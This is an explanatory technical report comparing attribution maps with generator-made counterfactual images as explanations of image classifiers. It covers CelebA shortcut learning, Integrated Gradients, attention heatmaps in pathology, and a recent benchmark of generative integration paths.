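# Counterfactual images from generative models and pixel attribution maps as explanations of image classifiers

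## What an attribution map and a counterfactual image each show

Attribution maps and counterfactual images are two ways to explain the output of an image classifier. A classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that scores an image for each of a fixed set of classes. An attribution map gives each pixel or region a number for how much it contributed to one of those scores. Drawn over the image, the numbers form a heatmap, which many researchers call a saliency map. A counterfactual image is an edited version of the original image that the classifier puts in a different class. Most current methods make the edit with a generator, a second network trained on a collection of images to produce new, realistic ones.

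Researchers want such explanations because a classifier can reach the right answer by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists several known cases, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut, so test accuracy stays high.

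### A classifier for blond hair

CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, is a standard example. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "Blond Hair", "Heavy Makeup" and "Male". The "Male" label records how someone else classified the face by its appearance. The labels are correlated. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that women appear in 94% of the photographs labelled blond and in almost all of those labelled heavy makeup. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) measured a correlation of −0.667 between heavy makeup and "Male", and their clustering grouped blond hair with makeup and lipstick.

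A network that learns to detect blond hair from these photographs can therefore do well by responding either to the colour of the hair or to signs that the face is a woman's. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard network on 162,770 of the photographs, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. The network classified 94.8% of test photographs correctly, but when the test set was split into four groups by hair colour and sex, its accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%.

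That gap strongly suggests a shortcut, but it doesn't show what in the photographs the network responds to. Sagawa and colleagues could also compute the second number only because they already thought sex might matter and had a label for it. Explaining individual decisions might reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to look for.

### One photograph, two explanations

Given a photograph of a blond woman wearing lipstick, the classifier returns a logit, its raw score for "blond" before conversion to a probability. It predicts "blond" if the logit is positive and "not blond" if it is negative. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and a logit of about 4.6 to a probability of 0.99.

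An attribution map divides the credit for that logit among the pixels, in some methods by comparison with a baseline image such as an all-black one. Suppose the map is bright over the hair and faint elsewhere. The location is reassuring, but the map doesn't show which property of the hair the classifier responded to. The same pixels carry colour, length and style, and Delzer and Bender count hairstyle among the cues to a person's sex. The map therefore fits a classifier that responds to blondness and one that responds to long hair as a mark of women equally well.

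A counterfactual image for the same photograph might show the same woman with darker hair and a logit just below zero. The edit makes the property visible, since the colour changed and the length did not. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) built a method that produces several different edits of one photograph, and tried it on a CelebA classifier for blond hair. Some edits changed the hair colour. Others changed the male or female features of the face, for instance by adding a beard, and these also flipped the decision, which shows directly that the classifier uses those features as a shortcut.

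*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) describes a way to check for this across many images. The researchers made counterfactuals for a blond-hair classifier on 1,024 test photographs and ran the edited images through a separate classifier for "male". In the ordinary network, the two scores moved in opposite directions. In a network trained to do well on the group it classifies worst, the relation between the scores was slightly positive.

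A counterfactual image shows only one way to cross the boundary between the classes. The image of the woman with darker hair, for example, doesn't show how much her lipstick added to the original score. Subtracting the original image from the edited one produces something that looks like an attribution map, but it shows where the pixels changed rather than how much each pixel contributed to the score.

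An attribution map shows which parts of an image account for the classifier's output, and a counterfactual image shows what change to the image would alter the decision. Some researchers think only the second is worth asking about. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) proposes finding the region that would most change the output if plausible alternative content replaced it. In slides for a talk on the work, Chang, Creager and colleagues define an explanation as something that would have changed the answer had it been different, and one slide is titled "Saliency maps ask wrong question". Their method still produces a map, with a generator filling in the masked regions, so the two families are less distinct than their names suggest. They also concede in the slides that parts of images are "a blunt tool for explanation".

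### The search for the nearest realistic image

The idea of a counterfactual explanation for an automated decision goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which describes the ideal one as the closest possible world in which the score comes out differently, with the values altered as little as possible. For images, Bender and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem:

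$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, which the classifier puts in the class "blond", and $\tilde{x}$ is the edited one. The function $f$ is the classifier's logit, so the first condition requires the decision to flip. The data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of images that look like real data, and $d$ measures distance along it. So $\tilde{x}$ is the image nearest to the original among all realistic images that the classifier calls not blond.

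The condition on $\mathcal{M}$ does most of the work. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers, and almost every way of filling in that list gives static. Photographs of faces occupy a thin, curved sheet inside this enormous space. If the search may leave the sheet, it does. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the common version without the condition, which minimises a weighted sum

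$$\lambda \, L_{\text{pred}}(f(\tilde{x}), y') + D(\tilde{x}, x)$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures how far the output is from the desired class $y'$, $D$ is a distance between the two images, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On a modern network the minimum is often an adversarial example, meaning an image with a faint pattern of noise that flips the decision and that a person cannot see.

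Nobody has a formula for the set of realistic faces, so researchers use a generator to approximate it. A generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and the space of these codes is its latent space. A small move through latent space changes the image in ways that resemble real variation, such as darker hair or a turned head. Most counterfactual methods therefore search among the codes, or otherwise pass the edit through the generator, instead of adjusting pixels freely.

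Which edited image is nearest to the original also depends on the space in which distance is measured. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, edited CelebA faces until a classifier classified them as blond. They made adversarial images by changing pixels freely and counterfactuals by moving through the latent space of a generator. On average, the adversarial images were much closer to their originals in pixel space (2.84 against 19.10 for the counterfactuals) but farther away in latent space (473.72 against 138.35). Recolouring someone's hair changes thousands of pixels, but the result is another plausible face, which lies close to the original in latent space.

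Even with the right distance, the nearest image need not be the most useful one. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face on the border between smiling and serious, where a faint mixture of unrelated changes would flip the classifier's decision. They would prefer one clear change to the mouth. They also generate more than one image, because a classifier may depend on several features and the nearest image can leave some of them out.

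### Validity, plausibility and faithfulness

An edited image can go wrong in three separate ways.

An edit is valid if it changes the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier does depend on hair colour, and a realistic picture of the blond woman with slightly darker hair lowers its logit from 3 to 1. The classifier has responded to the change, but its decision is still "blond", so the edit is not valid. Edits often fail this way in practice. Bender and colleagues tried four methods on their blond-hair classifier, and between 51% and 92% of attempts flipped the decision, depending on the method.

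An edited image is plausible if it looks like real data. The adversarial images that Dombrowski and colleagues made fail only this criterion. In their illustration, the classifier assigns a probability of about 0.99 for blond to a face that is plainly not blond, the same as it assigns to the realistic counterfactual beside it. The difference between the adversarial image and the original resembles unstructured noise, and a person sees no change of hair colour. The edit is valid, and it describes the classifier correctly in the literal sense that the classifier does respond to that noise. However, it does not show which features of real faces matter.

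Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes what the classifier responds to. Suppose a classifier depends only on hair colour, but the generator has learned from CelebA that blond hair and lipstick tend to go together. When the generator darkens a blond woman's hair, it also removes her lipstick. The decision flips and the face looks real, so anyone comparing the two images would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses lipstick. A counterfactual can also miss a feature that the classifier does use. A generator trained on few images of blond men may be unable to draw one, in which case no edit will show how a beard affects the score.

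*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard this last failure is to spot. Altmeyer and colleagues used three methods to turn a handwritten nine into an image that a digit classifier classifies as a seven. The classifier gave all three results a very high probability of being a seven, but they look very different. One is almost indistinguishable from the original nine, another looks like an adversarial example, and the third, made with a generator, looks much more like a real seven. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that the third is not obviously the most faithful, because it depends on the generator as well as the classifier. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a similar concern about an earlier method that relies on an external encoder, the network that turns an image into a code.

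### What "fidelity" means in different papers

The word "fidelity" is common in this literature and has two incompatible uses. Altmeyer and colleagues define it as the degree to which an explanation approximates the classifier's predictions, so every valid counterfactual has full fidelity, including the adversarial ones. Bender and colleagues use it to mean a true description of what the classifier does. To measure it, they train a second network to imitate the classifier and check whether an edit that flips the classifier's prediction also flips the second network's. With one method, FastDiME, only 52.3% of the successful edits on the blond-hair classifier passed this test, though all of them have full fidelity under Altmeyer and colleagues' definition.

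*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds that authors use both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" to mean that an explanation captures the model's true behaviour, and that they formalise this idea in many ways. The usual test for attribution maps is to alter the pixels that the map marks as important and measure how much the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the rival tests share a core criterion, which is whether the explanation's claim about the model is correct. "Plausibility" has a second meaning in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) and in much work outside vision, where a plausible explanation is one that people find persuasive.

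In the rest of this report, "faithfulness" means a correct description of the classifier, "validity" means a changed decision, and "plausibility" means resemblance to real data. "Fidelity" is used only when a source gives its own measure that name. The weaker claim about a counterfactual image is that the classifier gives it a different class from the original, which anyone can check by running the classifier once. People usually also take the visible differences between the two images to be the features the classifier uses, and this stronger claim is in dispute.

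### The positions

Some researchers prefer maps because most methods compute them from the classifier alone, so there is no second network to distort the result. Others prefer counterfactual images because an edit can show a change of colour or image quality that a heatmap cannot. Bender and colleagues see the two as complementary and suggest using counterfactuals as the reference images that attribution methods need. The disagreement is partly about faithfulness, particularly whether a map predicts what happens when the image changes. It is also about generator contamination, where changes appear in the edit, or are missing from it, because of what the generator learned. Finally, it concerns global features, such as a colour cast or overall brightness, that are not confined to one part of the image, and interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a classifier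 might count light hair towards "blond" only when the face has no beard.

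## The case for attribution maps

The term "attribution map" covers several different calculations, and the argument that the maps depend only on the classifier applies better to some than to others.

### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

The simplest map is the gradient of the logit with respect to the image. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the logit would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Training a network also requires gradients, so standard software can compute the map with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

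However, a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns $x$ no importance, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A classifier's output may be similarly flat around a photograph of very blond hair, so that darkening the hair a little has no effect even though darkening it a lot would change the decision.

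Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline image to the photograph. The program starts with the baseline, usually an all-black image, blends in the photograph in small steps, and computes the gradient at each blend. The attribution of pixel $i$ is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by how far the pixel moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

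Here $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all photograph).

A function of two variables shows the arithmetic. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ with the input $(1, 2)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The points on the line between them are $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 2 everywhere, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $2x_2$, which equals $4\alpha$ on the line. So

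$$\text{IG}_1 = 1 \times \int_0^1 2 \, d\alpha = 2, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 2 \times \int_0^1 4\alpha \, d\alpha = 4.$$

The two attributions sum to 6, the output at $(1, 2)$. A common method that takes less computation multiplies each input by the gradient at $(1, 2)$, and would give 2 and 8.

Integrated Gradients attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Because a computer approximates the integral with a finite sum, programmers can use completeness to check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the difference, and they advise adding steps if it is further off.

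The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ causes trouble with dark objects. If the baseline is black, the factor is 0 for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no credit, whatever its gradient. For example, a one-pixel classifier for black hair could be $f(x) = 1 - x$, where $x$ runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. A black pixel and the black baseline both score 1, so there is no difference to attribute. Against a white baseline, the same pixel gets $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$, the full credit. An attribution therefore always depends on the chosen baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because it conveys an absence of objects. They noted that random noise does too, but thought that black might show edges more cleanly.

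### SHAP, Grad-CAM and occlusion

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It switches features one at a time from a reference value to their value in the photograph and records how much each switch changes the classifier's output. A feature's attribution is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all possible orders of switching the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as the continuous counterpart of this procedure, using gradients along a path instead of switches.

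Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $(1, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole line from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because when the variables are switched from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, whichever is switched second produces the change. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". They object more strongly to the amount of computation the Shapley value needs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and following even one order takes 10,000 runs of the classifier. Practical versions for images therefore sample the orders or switch whole regions at once.

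Grad-CAM usually uses the network's last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over each grid to get its weight, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is quick to compute but blurry. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) adds that Grad-CAM is poor at locating several objects of the same class and does not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

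Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. The program covers part of the image, runs the classifier again and records the drop in probability. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) moves a grey square of 29 by 29 pixels across the image three pixels at a time, which takes 4,356 runs for one photograph. LIME, a related method, greys out random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores.

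Ordinary photographs do not contain grey squares, so a classifier may react to the grey itself. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, their classifier recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. When they covered part of the car, the probability fell to 0.391. When they left the car visible and greyed out regions of the background, it fell to 0.003.

### Attention weights are not contributions

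A scanned tissue slide is too large for a classifier to process in one piece, so pathology systems cut it into thousands of tiles. In the usual design, which became popular after *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), an encoder turns tile $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$ and a small scoring network gives it a score $z_i$. The system then computes

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad h_{\text{slide}} = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

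and passes $h_{\text{slide}}$ to a final classifier. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ are all positive and sum to 1. Painting each tile according to its weight produces a heatmap at no extra cost, and many pathology papers present such a heatmap as the explanation.

However, a tile's attention weight only partly determines its contribution to the prediction. If the final classifier is linear, the slide's logit is the weighted average of the logits that the tiles would get alone. Suppose one tile has weight 0.7 and a logit of 0, a second has weight 0.2 and a logit of 10, and a third has weight 0.1 and a logit of −5. They contribute 0, 2 and −0.5 to the slide's logit of 1.5. An attention heatmap is brightest on the first tile, which contributes nothing, and does not show that the third counts against the diagnosis. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*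 (2024) also notes that attention weights do not show whether a tile counts for or against a diagnosis. Because the weights must sum to 1, some tiles also stand out on a slide with no disease. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports strong false-positive regions in the attention heatmaps of every healthy slide examined.

In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) measured how far attention departs from the evidence a system uses, with nine network designs on nine datasets. When they kept only the tiles with the most attention, average macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, dropped by 0.078. When they removed those tiles instead, it changed by only 0.033. This small change is weak evidence against attention because slides are repetitive. On one dataset, 73% of slides contained at least two separate sets of eight tiles that could each sustain the decision alone, so removing one set would do little harm even if the heatmap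 had picked it correctly. Attention also did much better than chance on that dataset. Keeping only the eight most-attended tiles lowered the probability by 0.077, compared with 0.176 for eight random tiles.

Some patch attribution methods are better than attention heatmaps. Integrated Gradients works on tiles as well as on pixels, and Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL*, redesigned the network so that its output is a sum of contributions, one from each tile. When critics in pathology say that heatmaps mislead, they often mean attention heatmaps, and part of their complaint doesn't apply to these methods. But *SCALE* (2026) objects that attention maps don't show which features of the tissue drive the decision, and this objection still applies, because an exact contribution for each tile wouldn't show them either.

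### What defenders claim

People who defend attribution maps point first to their independence from any second network, which holds for a gradient map and for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. The cost is low, and with a fixed baseline the same photograph gives the same map every time. (This is not true of every method. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's heatmaps can change with the random seed.)

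Defenders of attribution maps also point to mathematical guarantees. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that isolated errors in the map. If altering the pixels that are brightest in the map barely changes the classifier's score, the map may be wrong. But a collapse in the score doesn't confirm the map, because the altered image may look like nothing in the training data. Comparing the map with a box drawn around the object doesn't reliably reveal errors either, since the classifier may really use the background. In one of their examples, a butterfly photograph, the map assigns some of the credit to the leaf.

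Their axioms are conditions that any sensible division of credit should meet, and Integrated Gradients meets all of them:

- If the photograph and the baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature gets some credit.
- A feature that the function ignores gets none.
- Two networks that give the same output for every possible image get the same attributions, however their internals differ.
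- If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values, get equal credit.

The second condition matters most for the comparison with counterfactual images. If a classifier's output did not depend on the pixels around the mouth, Integrated Gradients would give them an attribution of exactly zero, whereas a generator might still change the lipstick. The guarantee is weaker in practice, because a trained network's output depends at least slightly on almost every pixel.

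The axioms also allow more methods than early accounts suggested. Sundararajan and colleagues described Integrated Gradients as one of a family of path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and proved that it is the only one that always treats interchangeable features equally. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a counterexample to a related claim, that completeness and three of the other axioms permit only paths that never double back, or averages over such paths. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 0)$. Using a path through $(0, 1)$ and then $(1, 1)$ satisfies the four axioms, but it gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ an attribution of −1, even though $x_2$ is 0 in both the baseline and the input.

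Attribution maps have helped people make discoveries about their models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few small lesions, positive around their edges and negative inside, which suggests that the network relies on the lesions' boundaries. In a chemistry network, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours were getting identical attributions, and they traced this to a design flaw that made the network treat those atoms alike.

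Even so, completeness guarantees only that the credits add up to the right total, and a map can satisfy it while dividing that total among the pixels in an unhelpful way. The axioms also don't guarantee that a map predicts what the classifier will do when the image changes, and impossibility theorems and sanity checks have since cast doubt on whether maps can do this.

### Early attempts to improve maps with a generator

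The weak point of these methods is what they substitute for a missing feature, such as the grey square or the black baseline. In the late 2010s several researchers tried to replace these substitutes with realistic content from an inpainter, a generator that fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings.

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* presents FIDO, a method that gives each pixel a probability of being kept. FIDO draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps with an inpainter, runs the classifier on the results, and adjusts the probabilities until a small set of kept pixels is enough to keep the score high. The final probabilities are the map, which took about a minute to compute for one image. On 1,533 ImageNet photographs, replacing the pixels that FIDO ranked highest lowered the score with fewer replacements than the older methods needed.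 Chang and colleagues used the same inpainter to make the map and to test it, which favours their method, although two weaker generative fills also beat blur and noise. They acknowledged that the method is limited by how well the inpainter predicts what belongs in the gaps.

FIDO often keeps an object and has an inpainter fill in the background. Agarwal and Nguyen found that, around a bird, the inpainter added more feathers and beaks. Reversing the task, so that the inpainter removed the object and extended the background, worked better. In a test on 1,000 bird photographs, a classifier still recognised 26.4% of the birds after blurring, 13.3% after greying out and 8.9% after inpainting. It recognised only 4.4% when random noise filled the bird's outline, so removing the evidence did not require a realistic image.

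Agarwal and Nguyen then added the inpainter to three existing methods and tested how often a box drawn from the map missed the object. The error rate fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for the sliding square and from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME. The third method learns a mask that blurs the evidence. Most of its improvement came from simplifying the search for the mask, which cut the error rate from 29.4% to 24.4% without any generator. Adding the inpainter then lowered it to 24.0%. The inpainter made a clearer difference on other tests, including one that blanks out the highest-ranked pixels first.

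### Whether maps need a generator

Recent methods also use generators to choose the path for Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, the standard method passes through dim versions of the photograph, which may look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into an image through many small steps. Running those steps backwards from a photograph finds the noise that would have produced it, and the intermediate images form a curved path from noise to photograph. Integrating gradients along this path produced much better scores than the standard method with a black baseline.

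In November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, argued that these comparisons had changed two things at once. They write any path from a baseline $x_0$ to a photograph $x_1$ as

$$\gamma(t) = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 + \xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is the deviation from the straight line and is zero at both ends. A generator replaces the black baseline with noise, and it also bends the path.

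Changing the baseline alters the total that the map divides among the pixels, $f(x_1) - f(x_0)$. By completeness, bending the path leaves that total unchanged and only moves credit from some pixels to others. The shape of the path matters only where pixels interact, so it would make no difference if the classifier simply added up a separate effect for each pixel. For $f(u, v) = uv$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the straight line gives each variable half the credit, while a path that raises $u$ first and then $v$ gives all the credit to $v$.

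One recent method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while minimizing a total, such as the squared distance moved. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed following the optimal path from noise to photographs, which they approximated with a flow model. When the total minimized is squared distance, however, each noise image travels to its photograph in a straight line, by a known theorem. If solved exactly, the method is therefore ordinary Integrated Gradients from a specially chosen baseline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their ablation, part of the method's performance came from the choice of baseline.

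Kavak and Wachinger also examined two diffusion methods, DDPath and DiffIG. The published algorithm for DDPath averages gradients without multiplying by how far the image moves at each step, so its attributions don't sum to the right total. DiffIG steers its path using a predictor trained on the same measure that its creators later used to evaluate it. With the steering switched off, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score.

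Kavak and Wachinger used photographs from ImageNet, a pet dataset and a flower dataset, with two classifiers for each, a convolutional network and a transformer. They compared fifteen methods on nine metrics. Five metrics measure whether changing highly ranked pixels changes the output, three measure whether the map falls on the object (the flower dataset has no outlines for this), and one measures whether the map changes when the method explains a different class. They ran the comparisons with each of two generators, a flow model called PixelDiT and an older diffusion model from OpenAI. Each comparison below that uses a single generator involved 48 statistical tests.

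The first experiment replaced the generator's curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints. With the diffusion model, the straight line did significantly better in 33 tests and worse in 3. With PixelDiT, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no clear difference in the other 25. The diffusion results support the abstract's promise to "debunk the claim that generative paths benefit IG", but the PixelDiT results support only the milder conclusion that the curved path brings no consistent benefit.

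Next they shuffled the noise images, so that each photograph got a baseline computed for a different photograph. If matching the noise to the photograph mattered, shuffling should have made the maps worse. Across both generators, it improved them in 33 tests and worsened them in 7.

They then dropped the generator and instead drew a baseline of random Gaussian noise, clipped to the valid pixel range, and connected it to the photograph with a straight line. A single draw beat the full diffusion method in 40 tests and lost in none. Against PixelDiT, it won 23 tests and lost 5.

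Finally, they averaged the maps from 16 random baselines, a method they call Expected Gaussian IG. With the same amount of computation, it beat an average over 16 differently shaped paths from a single baseline in 40 of 48 tests and did worse in one. It ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. The table gives average results on five of the nine metrics.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Brightest pixel on object | Similarity to map for another class (lower is better) |
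|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 71% | 0.612 |
| Diffusion model's path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 75% | 0.613 |
| PixelDiT's path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 79% | 0.585 |
| One Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 81% | 0.527 |
| Average over 16 Gaussian baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 85% | 0.400 |

The deletion metric removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, the insertion metric restores them in that order, and both track the probability of the class. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and compares each set's total attribution with the resulting drop in output.

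Random baselines also help with dark pixels. A black pixel differs from its reference in about five out of six draws, so it can receive attribution. The standard method failed visibly on a photograph of a dark ski mask.

The ranking leaves out three older methods that ran only on the convolutional network. Among them, Guided Grad-CAM put its brightest pixel on the object 91% of the time, though its maps barely changed from one class to another. The winning method also uses 16 times as many gradient calculations as a single path, so the single Gaussian draw is a fairer comparison with the generators. The tests replace each removed pixel with the dataset's average colour, which is close to mid-grey. The Gaussian baselines also average mid-grey, so the tests may favour random noise over black. This bias can't easily explain the wins over the generators, because their baselines are also noise.

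The result strengthens the case for attribution maps, since the best maps in the comparison were made using only the classifier and a random number generator. But Kavak and Wachinger did not test generative methods that follow curved paths through the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them. They also concede that generative models may still be valuable where an explanation needs a structured, semantic counterfactual, such as the same face with darker hair.

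## The case for counterfactual images made by a generator

A picture of the same face with darker hair is hard to produce with the classifier alone, because an unconstrained search over pixels usually ends in an adversarial example, where faint noise flips the decision. Researchers use a generator mainly to rule out that noise.

### Why a free search over pixels ends in noise

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the noise with a very simple classifier, one whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose a program may change each value by at most a tiny amount $\epsilon$. To lower the logit as far as possible, it subtracts $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is negative. The logit then falls by

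$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon \, m \, n$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any one pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however big the image is, but the fall in the logit grows with $n$.

A 128-by-128 colour image has 49,152 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the average weight is 0.01, a change of 0.01 per value lowers the logit by about 4.9, which would take a photograph of a blond woman from a logit of 3 to −1.9. On a screen with 256 brightness levels, each value would move by two or three levels, in a pattern that looks random.

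The same search usually has the same outcome in deep networks, even though they are not weighted sums. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that such changes give the user no real feedback. One solution is to train the classifier to resist these changes. Attacks on a classifier trained this way, called adversarially robust, tend to produce visible and meaningful changes. However, robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

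### Searching among a generator's codes

Latent-space search leaves the classifier as it is and restricts the edit instead. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the basic recipe, which works with any generator that can represent an image by a short code. An encoder turns the photograph into a code $z$. The generator $g$ turns the code back into an image, the classifier scores it, and the program adjusts the code in small steps. To lower the logit $f$, each step is

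$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \, \nabla_z f(g(z)), \qquad \nabla_z f(g(z)) = J_g(z)^{\top} \, \nabla_x f(g(z))$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $J_g(z)$ is a table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes.

The second equation shows why the noise mostly disappears. The vector $\nabla_x f$ is the ordinary, noisy pixel gradient. Multiplying it by the table adds up the gradient over all the pixels that each code number controls. A number that darkens the hair gets a large gradient only if the classifier responds consistently to darkening across the whole head of hair. Noise patterns that no small change to the code can produce drop out of the sum.

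*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) applied this idea to chest X-rays with a simple autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The autoencoder and the classifier did not need to be trained together. The paper notes that the method is limited by what the autoencoder can represent. An earlier method, REVISE, penalizes moving far from the original image, but Dombrowski and colleagues dropped the penalty and followed only the classifier's gradient.

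### One decision, many counterfactuals

A code with only two numbers is enough to show how the search works, and also that its answer is not unique. Let $z_1$ be the lightness of the hair and $z_2$ the amount of makeup, and suppose the classifier's score for "blond" is

$$s(z) = 2z_1 + z_2 - 3.$$

A photograph with the code $(2, 1)$ scores $4 + 1 - 3 = 2$, so the classifier labels it blond. The boundary between the classes is the line where the score is 0.

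The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to $(2, 1)$. To lower it by 2, we move the code by $-\tfrac{2}{2^2 + 1^2}(2, 1) = (-0.8, -0.4)$ to $(1.2, 0.6)$, where the score is $2.4 + 0.6 - 3 = 0$. Moving any further in this direction flips the decision. The decoded image has somewhat darker hair and somewhat less makeup.

Changing $z_1$ alone by −1 also reaches the boundary, and so does changing $z_2$ alone by −2. One decision therefore has many counterfactuals, all correct. But someone who saw only the edit to the hair would learn nothing about the makeup.

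Which edit is nearest depends on the distance measure. In straight-line distance, the mixed edit has length 0.89, the hair edit 1 and the makeup edit 2. The $\ell_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, raises the mixed edit's length to 1.2 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the hair edit becomes the nearest. Many methods penalise the $\ell_1$ distance because doing so favours edits that change few things.

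The answer also depends on how the generator scales its codes. Suppose another generator records makeup in units ten times as large, so that the photograph's code is $(2, 0.1)$ and the score is $2z_1 + 10z_2 - 3$. The classifier scores every face as before, but the shortest move now lowers the makeup by 1.92 of the old units and the hair by only 0.04. A search for the nearest code would return an edit that looks as if it changes only the makeup.

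### Realistic images can still be adversarial

In real generators this distortion varies from place to place, so equal steps in latent space can produce very unequal changes in the image. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) warns that a search that ignores this distortion may leave the data manifold. The generator learned to decode only latent codes like those used in training, and gradient steps can move the search away from those codes.

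Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) add in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that staying on the manifold is not enough either. A powerful generator can draw so much fine detail that the search finds a realistic face that the classifier happens to get wrong. Such an image is an adversarial example even though it contains no strange noise.

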